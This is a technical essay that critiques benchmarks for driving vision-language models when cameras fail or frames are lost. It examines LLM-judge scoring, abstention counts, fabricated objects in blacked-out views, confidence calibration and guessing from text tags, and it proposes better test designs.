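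Such errors don't necessarily cancel out over many questions. On open questions about the scene, the judge's average score for Qwen2-VL 7B rises from 15.33 with clean images to 32.56 with no images.

The oddest average is GPT-4o's planning score, which is 75.75 on clean images and 73.21 with only black images, but 84.08 under Camera Crash. Losing some cameras should not make its plans better than they are with all cameras or with none. The average covers 600 questions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. GPT-4o's ROUGE-L score barely changes, from 6.54 to 6.47, so there is no sign that its answers moved closer to the references.

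The judge may have preferred the style of those answers, but a clerical error is also possible. In the same supplement, DriveLM-Agent's ROUGE-L scores for prediction match its accuracy scores for perception in all 17 settings, so someone probably copied a row into the wrong table. Until someone grades GPT-4o's answers again, the 84.08 shouldn't count as evidence that the model performs well when cameras fail.

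Better instructions help the judge distinguish between answers. Xie and colleagues found that it scored different answers very similarly when it was given only the reference answer and the answer to be scored. Adding a rubric, the question and a description of the scene spread the scores out. In one case, a model recommended slowing down or stopping because of a truck, but the reference answer was to keep going at the same speed. With the rubric alone, the judge gave the model's answer 86 points. Adding the question lowered the score to 65, and adding a description of the object lowered it to 60.

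Even then, the judge gave half the points for the right action to an answer that recommended the opposite of the reference. More detail about the scene might have lowered the score further. In another scene, GPT-4o advised preparing to steer right, where the vehicle could have hit a white car, and still got 86 points because the judge had no information about that car.

Scene context can expose a wrong guess, but it cannot show whether a correct statement came from an image or from a guess. It also makes a lucky guess look well founded. The two answers that each got 75 points were already scored with a detailed rubric and a description of the car.

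To measure fabrication, the tester should tell the judge which views were missing and which objects appeared only in them. The judge can then label each answer as an abstention, a fabrication or neither, instead of scoring its general quality. A separate check against the reference can measure correctness. Before relying on the judge's labels, the tester should compare a sample of them with labels from people. The sample should include many fluent answers that a model gave without any image.

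## Testing whether the model notices the missing view

Suppose the rear camera sends only a black image. A tester can ask an ordinary question and check whether the reply mentions the black image, or ask directly which camera has failed. The tester can also name the failure in the question and check whether the answer changes, or compare the model's confidence with and without the image.

A model can pass one of these four tests and fail another, which a single "awareness" score would hide. For example, it might correctly identify the rear camera as dead when asked, then confidently describe the traffic behind the car.

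### Mentioning the fault unasked

This test is the closest of the four to real use, because a passenger who wants to know what is behind the car won't first ask whether the rear camera works.

DriveBench's prompt requires an explanation with every multiple-choice and yes/no answer, so a model can mention a fault there. Xie and colleagues conclude that models mention image damage only when the question mentions it. They base this on reading the replies and don't report how often a model mentioned a fault unasked.

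One Frame Lost example shows four models' lists of the important objects in a scene. None of the printed answers mentions a black image. GPT-4o's answer labels each object with the image it appears in, using the front, front left, front right and back right images. It omits the back and back left images without comment, although the reference answer includes a pickup and an SUV behind the car. GPT-4o may well have listed only what was visible, but a reader would think the road behind was empty.

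To turn such examples into a rate, a tester can count the replies that say a particular camera shows nothing. A vague remark such as "visibility is limited" shouldn't count, because it would fit almost any scene. The tester also needs the false alarm rate, since a model that often reports nonexistent faults may report a real one only by chance.

A test of whether a model notices a missing view needs an answer format that lets the model say so. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) replaced a single front image with a blank one and asked six open models for a yes or a no. They left unclear replies out of the accuracy figures, so a model that answered "I can't see an image" would have received no credit. For a smaller set of questions, they also asked some of the models for a short explanation, where such remarks are easier to find.

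### Identifying the fault when asked

Xie and colleagues also tested the models with multiple-choice questions directly about the damage. The models had to identify the type of damage or, for Camera Crash and Frame Lost, the number of cameras affected. The researchers report results by group, and the sensor group combines these two missing-image faults with Saturate, which only changes the strength of the colours. Scores in this group range from 9.0% for DriveLM-Agent to 52.25% for the largest Qwen2-VL.

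Including Saturate makes these scores hard to interpret. If the three faults count equally, the largest Qwen2-VL could have averaged between 28% and 78% on the two missing-image faults, depending on how well it recognized Saturate's colour change, while DriveLM-Agent could have averaged at most 13.5% on them.

Most models did much better on the weather group than on the sensor group. The 7B version of Qwen2-VL scored 76.7% on weather and 22.8% on sensors. That is surprising, because a black picture should be easier to spot than fog. One possible reason for the gap is that some sensor questions require counting. Another is that Camera Crash and Frame Lost look identical in images from a single moment, so if both names were among the options, even a perfect model would have to guess between them.

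The two driving specialists did worst, with Dolphins at 9.4%. If the questions had four options, random guessing would score 25%, so these models may have failed to give usable answers. DriveLM-Agent also scored only about 21% on weather. Its training on one fixed set of driving questions may have left it unable to handle a new kind of question. If so, its score is weak evidence of whether it can detect a black image.

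A clearer test would give the model all six images and ask which, if any, are blank. The tester could then score each camera separately and include sets where every camera works.

### Naming the fault in the question

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues told each model the type of damage as part of the question and measured how its multiple-choice accuracy changed. The table lists these changes, in percentage points, beside each model's score for identifying sensor faults.

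| Model | Identifies sensor faults | Change under Camera Crash | Change under Frame Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 52.25% | +7.19 | +11.01 |
| GPT-4o | 44.25% | −12.94 | −10.99 |
| InternVL2 8B | 29.92% | −17.51 | −0.23 |
| Phi-3.5 | 25.58% | −16.37 | −9.31 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 24.08% | −1.27 | −0.26 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 22.83% | −20.94 | −29.85 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 21.83% | −6.13 | −18.29 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 18.83% | −2.79 | −8.97 |
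| Phi-3 | 16.83% | +3.03 | +8.29 |

A drop in score can be a good sign, because DriveBench counts abstentions as errors. A model that stops guessing when its only image is black loses the points it used to get by guessing correctly. Xie and colleagues found that more replies expressed uncertainty when the question named the damage, and they interpret the falling scores as a sign that some models are aware of it.

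The scores alone can't confirm that the model notices the missing view. Under Camera Crash, GPT-4o's score fell from 50% to about 37%. It would have scored 37% if it had abstained on about a quarter of the questions and answered the rest as well as before, but it would also have scored close to that if it had never abstained and had picked among the three options almost at random. Only a count of abstentions can distinguish caution from confusion here.

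A model may be wrong to abstain. In DriveBench's single-camera questions, the one image supplied may be clear because a different camera failed. If the question mentions a camera crash and the model declines to answer despite a clear image, it is relying on the question's wording rather than the image.

The question's wording itself seems to have an effect. GPT-4o's accuracy also fell when the question named damage that left much of the scene visible, by 8.7 points for extra brightness and 14.3 points for heavy video compression. Across the 13 kinds of damage that don't remove whole images, the average fall was about 7 points. Much of the fall under Camera Crash could therefore be a general effect of mentioning damage in the question.

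The rises in accuracy are also hard to interpret. Qwen2-VL 72B and Phi-3, the two models whose accuracy rose under both faults, score below chance when every image is black. If they score this low because they often abstain, the warning may have led them to choose the most common answer, "going ahead", more often. Their accuracy would then rise even though they had become less cautious.

The two LLaVA-1.5 models barely reacted in most cases. Because these models identify weather and blur well, Xie and colleagues conclude that the models are aware of the damage but answer from habit. That may be true of fog, but the evidence is much weaker for missing images, since the two models identified sensor faults only 19% and 24% of the time.

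A better design would include false warnings as well as a "cannot tell" option. The tester would ask each question four times, with the view present or missing and with or without a warning that it is missing. A model that uses the warning sensibly abstains when the view it needs is missing and answers despite the warning when that view is present, whereas a suggestible model abstains whenever it is warned.

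### Knowing which view holds the evidence

Noticing a black image helps little if the model doesn't know whether the question depends on that image. *Where Does the Answer Come From?* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with working cameras. Its benchmark has 122 questions from 73 nuScenes scenes in which road users might get in each other's way, such as when a pedestrian crosses or a car cuts in. The questions ask why a risk exists, what would happen if something were different, or what a road user will do next.

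The researchers projected each road user's three-dimensional box into the six images to find the evidence view. Annotators then checked the questions and removed those where no single view gave the clearest evidence. The researchers ran three tests: choosing the view from all six images, answering with only the correct view supplied, and choosing the view and answering together from all six. The table gives the multiple-choice results.

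| Model | Chooses the right view | Answers correctly when given that view | Gets both right from six images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.6% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 86.9% | 66.9% |
| Gemini | 74.1% | 89.3% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.6% | 66.4% | 43.5% |
| InternVL3 | 61.5% | 82.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.6% | 78.7% | 8.4% |

Wang and colleagues take the drop between the last two columns to mean that finding the view is a major bottleneck. But part of the drop comes from the last column's stricter scoring, which requires two correct responses instead of one. Their appendix makes it possible to estimate how much. When Claude did the two tasks separately, it got both right on 97 of the 122 questions, or 79.5%. So about 10 of the 16 points Claude lost come from counting wrong views as failures, and only about 6 from having to do both tasks at once. For GPT-5.4, the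 split is about 14 and 6.

In 192 of the 732 cases across the six models in the same appendix, a model chose the wrong view but answered correctly. The appendix pairs each view choice with an answer from the test in which the model received the correct view, so the model had the right evidence when it answered. Wang and colleagues treat these cases as right answers based on the wrong evidence, but the counts don't show how often a model reaches a right answer from the wrong camera.

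The benchmark also consists mostly of front questions. The percentages in the breakdown by region imply 88 front questions, 26 side questions, 2 rear questions and 6 with no supporting view. If "front" means the front camera alone, a model that always chose it would score 72%, well above Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3 and only 2 points below Gemini.

Wang and colleagues list a bias towards the front camera among the models' typical errors, and the results for every model except Qwen2.5-VL-7B are consistent with this. Claude found the right view for 97% of the front questions but only 46% of the side questions, and the others show a similar gap. Confusion between neighbouring side views may explain some of the gap. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the right view for none of the 88 front questions, which is far worse than guessing and suggests that it mixed up the camera names or the order of the images.

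The questions with no supporting view matter most for testing missing cameras. The text says there are five, but the scores come in steps of one sixth, which implies six. Claude and Qwen2.5-VL-7B each correctly replied "none" once, and the other four models never did. This is a poor result even for so few questions, because a model that abstained correctly half the time would have only a 1 in 64 chance of failing all six. But a few badly chosen questions could have misled every model in the same way, and the prompt told models to choose "none" only if no view directly supported the question.

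Testers could get many more such cases from the same benchmark by blacking out the evidence view. Each of the 116 answerable questions would then test whether the model switches to "none". Testers would first have to check that the other five images don't also answer the question, because the annotators only made sure no other view was equally good.

### Judging whether the remaining views are enough

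In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) withheld camera views from newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They used 55 questions for which they knew which view contained the evidence, split the six cameras into two sets of three, and gave the model one set at a time. The prompt named the missing cameras, so the models only had to judge whether the missing views mattered.

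The researchers had each model answer a question, indicate whether its images were enough to settle it, and predict the answer it would give with all six images. They then supplied all six and compared the answers. In the median case, restoring the views changed 28.7% of the answers on the driving questions, and the models rarely predicted these changes. The researchers also ran the test on films, mathematical functions and network diagrams. The median share of predicted changes was no higher than 9.6% in any of the four tasks.

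Javadov and colleagues define a silent sufficiency failure as a case where a model labels its input sufficient but changes its answer after receiving the rest. Across the four tasks, most models seldom labeled their input insufficient, but the label was often correct when a model used it.

The wording of the prompt explains part of the result, because it included a hint that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that hint for two models raised the median share of predicted changes on the film task from 10.3% to 32.0%. But actual changes still outnumbered predicted ones in 52 of 64 comparisons under four alternative wordings.

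The first answer came with a long self-assessment and the second didn't, so some answers may have changed because of the difference in prompts rather than the restored images.

A model can also give the same answer after losing the view that supports it. In 59.3% of cases, the models gave the same answer from either set of three cameras as from all six, although only one set contained the evidence view. Without that view, they may have relied on weaker clues or guessed. The test counts the unchanged answer as a sign that the missing cameras made no difference, even though the model had no good basis for its answer without the evidence view.

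### Checking whether confidence falls

A tester can measure a model's confidence by asking it to state a number in its reply or by reading the probability it assigns to its answer. When a camera fails, the model's confidence should fall on questions that depend on the lost view and stay about the same on the others. A fall across all questions might only mean that black images are unfamiliar to the model.

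When a view is missing, a model's confidence should still be calibrated, meaning that answers given with 50% confidence are right about half the time. Its confidence doesn't have to fall to zero. Half of DriveBench's answers about an object's motion are "going ahead", so a model with no image could reasonably give that answer 50% confidence. Suppose that with the rear image, a model's average confidence is 85% and its accuracy is 80%, and that without the image its accuracy falls to 50%. If its confidence stays at 85%, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 5 points to 35.

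*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on multi-camera questions under glare, but did not test missing images. Under glare, the model's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 29.5%, and the average gap between its confidence and accuracy grew from 49.5 to 63.4 points, so its confidence seems not to have fallen.

An example from Xie and colleagues shows the same problem with no image. Some of DriveBench's planning questions ask for an action and its probability. When asked how to respond to the motorcycle in the back left view, the largest Qwen2-VL called the probability "high" both with the image and without it. The LLM judge gave the answer without the image 12 of the 15 points for confidence and the answer with the image only 5, so relying on that score would reward unfounded confidence.

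Wang and colleagues also asked models for a confidence score when they chose a view, but their results don't include these scores. Comparing the scores before and after blacking out the evidence view would be an easy way to test whether a model notices that the view is missing.

However, a model's written confidence scores may not respond much to its reasoning. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied the reasoning that came before Qwen3-VL-8B's stated confidence. In roughly two thirds of cases, the model's confidence in what it had seen barely changed. It is therefore safer to record the model's internal probabilities too, where they are available.

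## Testing whether the model makes up what the missing camera would have shown

When the only image that shows the vehicle behind the car has gone black, the input contains no evidence of whether that vehicle is turning, so any answer other than an abstention is a guess. This makes the case simpler to score than one where neighbouring views still contain part of the evidence.

DriveBench's multiple-choice questions about how an object is moving come close to it, because the model usually receives only one image with each.

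### Accuracy with missing images

The table gives accuracy on these 200 questions, in percent. Guessing at random among the three options would score about 33%, and always choosing "going ahead" would score 50%.

| | Clean | Camera Crash | Frame Lost | All images black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (15 keyframes) | 93.3 | 80.0 | 40.0 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 57.0 | 58.5 |
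| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (both sizes) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 31.0 | 26.5 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 39.0 | 29.5 | 23.5 |
| InternVL2 8B | 56.5 | 50.5 | 31.0 | 23.5 |
| DriveLM-Agent | 40.0 | 39.5 | 29.5 | 23.0 |
| Oryx | 51.0 | 32.5 | 29.0 | 19.0 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 32.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Dolphins | 7.0 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 9.0 |

These figures come from the preprint by Xie and colleagues. They repeat the clean and all-black scores for seven of the models in the main text of the conference version, and all 14 match the preprint.

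People received the same single image as the models, and their scores correspond to 14, 12 and 6 right answers out of 15. With so few answers, their true accuracy under Frame Lost could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 68%. Xie and colleagues also avoided reusing keyframes across kinds of damage, so people mostly saw different scenes, and some may have been harder than others. Still, chance would not easily produce the fall from 14 right answers to 6 when the image was missing.

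Phi-3.5, Qwen2-VL 7B and LLaVA-1.5 seem to be guessing, because the last column shows that they score about as well when there is nothing to see. A robust model would work out the answer from whatever evidence was left, but a single-camera question with a black image leaves none. The first three columns alone could therefore make these models look more robust than they are.

Similar scores with clean and black images don't prove that these models ignore their images. GPT-4o got 118 questions right with clean images and 119 with black ones, but the two sets of right answers could be almost identical or have as few as 37 questions in common. If they are almost identical, GPT-4o probably relied on the text both times. If they differ a lot, the images changed its answers without improving its total. Testers should publish the answers to each question so that readers can tell which happened.

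GPT-4o's scores are also puzzling because they didn't drop when every image was missing, but fell by 7.5 to 9 points when only some were. A black image should affect a single-camera question the same way in both runs. Xie and colleagues describe the setting with every image missing both as "fully black images" and as "no image". GPT-4o may guess when it gets no image but sometimes decline to answer when it gets a black one, though this is speculation that only its replies could confirm.

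The multiple-choice questions about the car's own behaviour are even less useful for measuring how much accuracy a model loses without usable images. GPT-4o scores 25.5% with clean images and 24% with black ones, both about the same as random guessing. Qwen2-VL 72B's score rises from 23% to 36.5% when the images are black. People get about 67% right on clean images, 60% under Camera Crash and 40% under Frame Lost, so the faults remove evidence that people can use.

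### How the question gives the answer away

In one DriveBench question, the model must say how the object "c2, CAM_BACK, 0.5443, 0.5639" is moving. The tag places the object near the middle of the rear image, where a vehicle is probably following in the same lane. "Going ahead", the correct answer here, is therefore a sensible guess even without the image.

GPT-4o seems to have answered this question the same way under Bit Error. The damage had scrambled the object beyond recognition, but GPT-4o explained that the object was slightly to the right of the image's centre, suggesting that it was aligned with the road. It could have got all of that from the tag. An explanation that mentions an object's position but not its type, colour or other visible features is therefore a useful warning sign, though a model can invent a colour too.

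Xie and colleagues also plotted the answers Qwen2-VL 7B gave without images, by camera and by position in the picture. They concluded that the model can guess from these text cues.

The tag seems to help models guess better than always giving the most common answer. Always choosing "going ahead" gets 100 questions right, while GPT-4o gets 119 right with no image, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Part of this difference may come from how Xie and colleagues built the benchmark, since they favoured cases that GPT-4o had interpreted correctly. If GPT-4o had guessed some of those from the tag, the selection kept its correct guesses and discarded the wrong ones. Phi-3.5 and Qwen2-VL 7B didn't have this direct advantage and still got 117 and 113 right without images, but they may tend to make the same guesses as GPT-4o.

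A tester can check for this kind of guessing by keeping the image black and changing only the tag. For example, the new tag can place the object at the edge of the rear image instead of the middle, or in the back left camera instead of the rear one. If the model's answer changes, the text must be responsible, because the black image gives the model no other information. If the answer stays the same, the model may be giving a fixed default answer, as LLaVA-1.5 does.

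### What a low score can mean

When every image is black, five models score below the one-in-three chance level, not counting Dolphins, which scores below it on clean images too. Refusals and replies that don't match an option earn no points, so the model with the larger drop may be the safer one. For example, Qwen2-VL 72B loses 30.5 points under Frame Lost and the 7B version loses 3, but the 72B model may have lost points because it declined to answer.

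Counts of refusals would settle this, but Xie and colleagues plot only the replies that match one of the options and don't say how many they left out. A rough calculation can still show how wide the range of possibilities is. Half of the correct answers are "going ahead". Suppose that the other half split evenly between left and right turns, and that the model has no useful clue about which is which.

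| What the model does when it picks an option | Score if it always picks one | Share of unusable replies that would give 23.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Always "going ahead" | 50% | 53% |
| Any of the three at random | 33% | 30% |
| Always one of the turns | 25% | 6% |

Qwen2-VL 72B's score of 23.5% with black images could therefore reflect anything from a few missing answers to more than half. Phi-3's score of 17.5% is more informative because, under the same assumptions, it implies that at least 30% of its replies were unusable. That conclusion would be weaker if left and right turns were unevenly split, or if the model tended to confuse left and right in the rear cameras.

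A model can give an unusable reply for reasons other than caution. Dolphins scores 7% on clean images, where it has no good reason to refuse. By the same calculation, at least 72% of its replies there were unusable, most likely because it couldn't handle the question format. A model might also ramble without stating a choice until it reaches the limit of 512 tokens (pieces of words) that Xie and colleagues set for each reply.

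The LLM judge's scores are a partial check on the accuracy figures, because the judge graded replies to the same questions. InternVL2's accuracy falls from 56.5% to 23.5% when the images go black, but its judge score rises from 46.6 to 52.5. The judge is supposed to reserve half its points for the correct option, so it probably accepted many answers that were counted as wrong. InternVL2 may have stated its choice in a form that the count missed. The mismatch is reversed for LLaVA-NeXT, whose accuracy of 34.5% with black images should be worth at least 17 points, but the judge gave it an average of 4.2.

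Both measures fall for Qwen2-VL 72B. Its judge score drops from 38 to 22 on these questions, and from 49 to 6 on the open questions about what will happen next. Refusals would explain this better than a formatting problem, since the judge often gives fluent guesses a good score. But the model can't be refusing every time, because Xie and colleagues print two replies it gave without images, one about the vehicle behind and one about the motorcycle at the back left, and both answers are made up. They chose those examples to illustrate fabrication, so the examples don't show how common it is.

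Testers can avoid all of this guesswork by sorting every reply as right, wrong, abstaining or unreadable. Sorting 200 short answers takes little time, and it is the only way to tell whether Qwen2-VL 72B or the 7B version behaves better when its image is missing.

### Objects that no image shows

Fabrications can be easier to spot on open questions because the model has to name objects. In the Frame Lost example printed in DriveBench, the reference list of important objects includes two trucks ahead and a black pickup and a black SUV behind. According to Xie and colleagues, GPT-4o lists objects it can see, while LLaVA-NeXT and DriveLM-Agent tend to name objects that appear in none of the supplied images.

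They don't mark which objects those are. In DriveLM-Agent's answer, the most likely candidates are two white sedans behind the car. The answer gives the right number of vehicles there but the wrong colour and type, so a lenient scorer might give it some credit. It also reports a white truck and a red light in front.

LLaVA-NeXT's answer lists three trucks, a fire hydrant on the pavement, a stop sign and a traffic light. It places the trucks in the centre, on the right and on the left of "the image", as if the model had received only one image. A reader can't tell which camera is supposed to show each truck, so the answer is hard to check and of little use to a driver. The LLM judge still gave it 58 points, against 60 for GPT-4o.

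The reference answer can't show whether the hydrant was there because it covers only the important objects. GPT-4o's list also includes things the printed part of the reference doesn't mention, such as a pedestrian and some fences. Labeling fabrications requires comparing each named object with both the images the model received and the originals that the black images replaced.

| Where the object appears | What the model did |
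|---|---|
| In an image that the model received | Probably saw it |
| Only in an original that the tester blacked out | Guessed, and was right |
| In none of the originals | Invented it or misread something else |

The second row matters because a comparison with the reference answer alone would count these guesses as correct. In DriveBench's example for Water Splash, which simulates drops on the lens, Xie and colleagues point out that most of the models mention traffic signals and pedestrians that aren't visible in the damaged images. The reference answer for that scene includes a red light and a person on a bicycle, so someone who checked only against it could easily conclude that the models had seen through the water.

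The Water Splash example also casts doubt on the white sedans as evidence of a reaction to lost frames. DriveLM-Agent's answer there has the same form, with four entries that each give an object and a direction, and one entry that appears twice. This time the list consists of a black car behind and three sedans in front. The model may have learned this template in training and may fill it with common vehicles whether or not the cameras work. To measure what the fault itself adds, the tester needs the same model's answer to the same question with all images intact:

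extra inventions = invented objects per answer during the fault − invented objects per answer with all images intact

The tester should also report how many invented objects the model places in the dead view. If the model mistakes a hedge in the front image for a lorry, that is a perception error it would also make with all six cameras working.

### Blank and noisy videos

More recent evidence comes from general video models. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on a benchmark called REVEAL, using a scoring rule that gives a model credit for reporting an empty input. Most of the benchmark's videos show everyday activities such as cooking, and none comes from a set of surround cameras.

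In one test, the researchers replaced every frame of a cooking video with black and asked which action came first or last, or in what order the actions happened. The correct answer was that the video was blank, and people gave it every time. Among the six models in the published comparison, GPT-5-nano gave it in 56.3% of cases and the other five in 8.5% to 18.1%. The models did worse on longer blank videos, even though these have more black frames to notice.

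Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest score on blank videos, 8.5%. Given an unrelated video instead, it correctly reported in 72.4% of cases that the action wasn't there, while no other model scored above 28%. So a model can be good at noticing that an action is missing from a normal video and still make up what happens in a blank one. A driving model that scores well on clean images may likewise fabricate details when an image goes black.

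REVEAL also includes a closer look at Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Sethuraman and colleagues compared the probabilities that it assigned to each possible next word when it saw a real video and when it saw random noise. They measured the difference as a KL divergence:

KL = sum over all words of P(word) × log(P(word) / Q(word))

Here P is the probability with the real video and Q is the probability with the replacement. The divergence is zero if the video makes no difference to the next word. When noise replaced the video, the divergence was 1.98 with a neutral question but only 0.10 with a leading question, which recited the steps for cooking an omelette before asking for the last action in the video. With black frames instead of noise, the divergence was 4.27 with the neutral question and 0.48 with the leading one.

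The model's output therefore depends on the video when the question doesn't hint at the answer, but hardly depends on it when the text already suggests one. The paper's summary describes near-identical outputs for real videos and noise in several models, but these detailed measurements cover only one model.

An object tag in a driving question is a weaker hint than a full recipe because it gives the object's position but not its movement, so the figure of 0.10 can't be assumed to hold for DriveBench. A tester with access to a model's internal probabilities could repeat the measurement on driving questions, first with the rear image intact and then with it blacked out. One version of each question would include the tag, and the other would ask about the vehicle behind in plain words. If the divergence is much smaller with the tag, the tag is encouraging the model to answer without using the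 image.

REVEAL's one driving test, on lane changes in clips filmed from a moving car, shows why a missing-camera test should also be run with the camera working. People scored 100%, while the models scored between 14% and 31% on a measure that combines missed lane changes with false reports of them. The models often said the car had stayed in its lane when it had not. If a model gives that answer with a working camera, the same answer with a failed camera is not evidence that the failure caused it.

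Two further tests resemble dropping frames. In the first, the researchers cut a meaningful part out of a video, presented the rest as complete and checked whether the model filled the gap with what usually happens. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 70% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and people answered 82%. On video summaries, which give a model more room to invent the missing part, Gemini's score fell to 38% and people's only to 78%.

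In the second, the models had to report cuts of at least eight seconds or frames in shuffled order. People succeeded in 97% of cases, Gemini in 30.6% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B in 2.8%. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 110 metres in eight seconds. Dropouts in a driving test are usually much shorter, so a model that reads only one camera would probably miss them too. In a surround view, the other cameras keep recording, and their frames could reveal the dropout.

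REVEAL also tests whether models accept false claims about a video. The user poses as an expert, states something plausible but wrong and asks whether it is true. People rejected 89.6% of these claims, Gemini 78.9%, GPT-5-nano 48.1% and every open model under 42%. Training a model to follow instructions seems to make it accept more false claims, since the base version of Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 37.8% and the instruction-trained version 29.1%.

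A question about an object in a dead camera's view also assumes that the object exists. A tester can make the test stricter by asking about an object that was never there. The tester checks the original rear image by eye to find an empty stretch of road, blacks out the image, and adds a tag pointing to that spot. Any description of the object's motion is then fabricated and can't be right by luck. The tester should ask the same question with the rear image intact, where a good model replies that it sees nothing at that spot. A model that describes a vehicle in both cases is following the question's assumption and would probably do so with any camera.

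## Testing whether the model reasons from the cameras that remain

When a camera is dead, the other cameras may still provide clues about what is in its view. Suppose the back left camera has failed, and a car catching up in the left lane leaves the rear camera's view but doesn't appear in the front left camera's. The car is probably in the 35° that only the dead camera covers. A model that reads video could work this out, but a correct answer doesn't prove that it did, because it could also have guessed.

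### A yardstick from older networks

Two tests from 2022, both on map-building networks without a language model, give a rough idea of what to expect. In *Cross-view Transformers for real-time Map-view Semantic Segmentation*, Zhou and Krähenbühl (2022) trained a network on all six nuScenes cameras to map the vehicles around the car. They then removed up to three randomly chosen cameras from each sample and measured the overlap between the mapped and actual vehicles. The overlap fell linearly with the number of cameras removed. Given the nuScenes camera angles, losing one, two or three random cameras hides on average about 12%, 26% and 42% of the 360° view around the car, which is also close to linear. Zhou and Krähenbühl conclude that the network got worse only in the parts of the scene that the remaining cameras didn't cover.

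By the same standard, a driving vision-language model should lose accuracy only on questions about what it can no longer see.

The second test shows that the loss depends on more than the size of the hidden angle. In *BEV-SAN*, Chi, Liu and colleagues (2022) blocked one camera at a time for BEVDepth, a bird's-eye-view detector. Its detection score fell from 0.296 to 0.228 (23%) without the front camera, to 0.242 (18%) without the front right and to 0.265 (10%) without the front left. Blocking any one of these cameras hides 40° that no other camera covers, or 11% of the circle. The researchers call the front camera the most important of the six, although their table leaves out the three rear-facing ones.

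They also say that their own detector is more robust, losing only 3.8 points without the front camera. They seem to have subtracted its score without that camera from BEVDepth's clean score instead of its own, 0.310. Measured from its own clean score, it loses 5.2 points, still less than BEVDepth's 6.8. On the broader nuScenes score, which also counts how accurately a detector describes objects, it loses 4.1 points, more than BEVDepth's 1.8.

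### How MVDriveBench was made

The largest test of this kind on language models is the front-camera test in MVDriveBench, which has 4,303 questions about 2,418 videos. Liu and colleagues took clips from a public NVIDIA collection of real drives. They gave Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model from Alibaba, only the front video of each clip and asked whether a driver would need the other views. They kept the clips where the model answered yes, and the model marked the key moment in each.

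A model then watched five seconds of all six views and described the objects, their movements and the risks. In the same conversation, it wrote 12 questions with answers and reasons. The researchers set quotas for each type of manoeuvre so that common ones would not dominate. People removed questions that had wrong or ambiguous answers, or too little evidence. The finished set has fewer than two questions per video, so either the checkers rejected most of the questions or the researchers dropped many for other reasons.

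The 12 categories fall into three groups:

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Motion | Relative motion, object motion, object tracking, the car's own motion |
| Scene across views | Intentions, cross-view consistency, key objects, key events, risk |
| Driving decisions | Planning, what-if questions, whether a behaviour was reasonable |

Cross-view consistency means following an object from one camera to the next. Some questions have fixed options. Others take short or open answers, which Qwen3-8B, a small language model, grades against the reference answer and the written reasons.

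Liu and colleagues tested 23 models. With all six views, people scored 88.5 out of 100 and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 80.1. The five models specialized in driving or robotics scored between 45.7 and 54.4.

### The front camera alone

The researchers then repeated the test with only the front view. Each cell in the table gives the score with six views, followed by the score with one.

| Model | Overall | Cross-view | Key objects | Planning |
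|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 → 78.8 | 76.7 → 76.5 | 73.5 → 73.2 | 94.0 → 92.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.3 → 78.4 | 78.0 → 87.3 | 74.0 → 59.2 | 93.9 → 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 74.3 → 65.1 | 89.4 → 42.7 | 67.9 → 54.6 | 97.0 → 98.1 |
| InternVL3-78B | 71.2 → 55.6 | 91.1 → 40.5 | 62.5 → 32.0 | 97.2 → 97.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.4 → 52.4 | 63.5 → 16.5 | 61.3 → 23.2 | 97.8 → 98.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 61.7 → 47.5 | 14.6 → 14.3 | 81.6 → 47.7 | 55.5 → 25.1 |
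| MiMo-VL-7B | 54.4 → 44.9 | 83.5 → 39.5 | 27.1 → 14.6 | 94.5 → 95.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 43.2 → 47.2 | 20.5 → 14.3 | 54.3 → 36.9 | 29.0 → 85.9 |

Overall scores fell for 21 of the 23 models, and eight lost more than 10 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that their questions depend strongly on several views.

That is a reasonable interpretation of the larger open models' key-object scores. Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost 38 points on that measure, and an object that appears only in a side or rear camera is hard to name without that camera.

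The best models' results are harder to explain. GPT-5.5 kept 98% of its score after losing five of its six views, far more than a map-building network could. Its score fell by 0.2 to 3 points in each of the 12 categories, and fell least in cross-view consistency, key objects and key events. If missing evidence had caused the losses, those three categories should have fallen most. The model may have answered mostly from the front view and the wording of the questions, both with all six views and with one.

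Gemini 3 Pro's overall score barely changed, but it lost 14.8 points on key objects and 10.5 on relative motion. Gains in other categories offset these losses, so its steady overall score isn't evidence that it doesn't need the other cameras.

### Whether the questions need several views

Gemini 3 Pro's largest gain was on cross-view consistency, where its score rose by 9.3 points when only one camera remained. If the 12 categories are roughly equal in size, each has about 360 questions, and chance alone would rarely produce a rise this large.

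A skewed set of answers could explain this result. With six views, Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3-VL-30B and MiMo-Embodied-7B all scored exactly 14.6 in this category. With one view, they and GLM-4.1V-9B all scored 14.3. These matches suggest that the models give the same answer every time, or that the software extracts the same wrong option from their replies. With six views, Qwen3.5-27B had the best key-object score of all 23 models, so poor vision is an unlikely reason.

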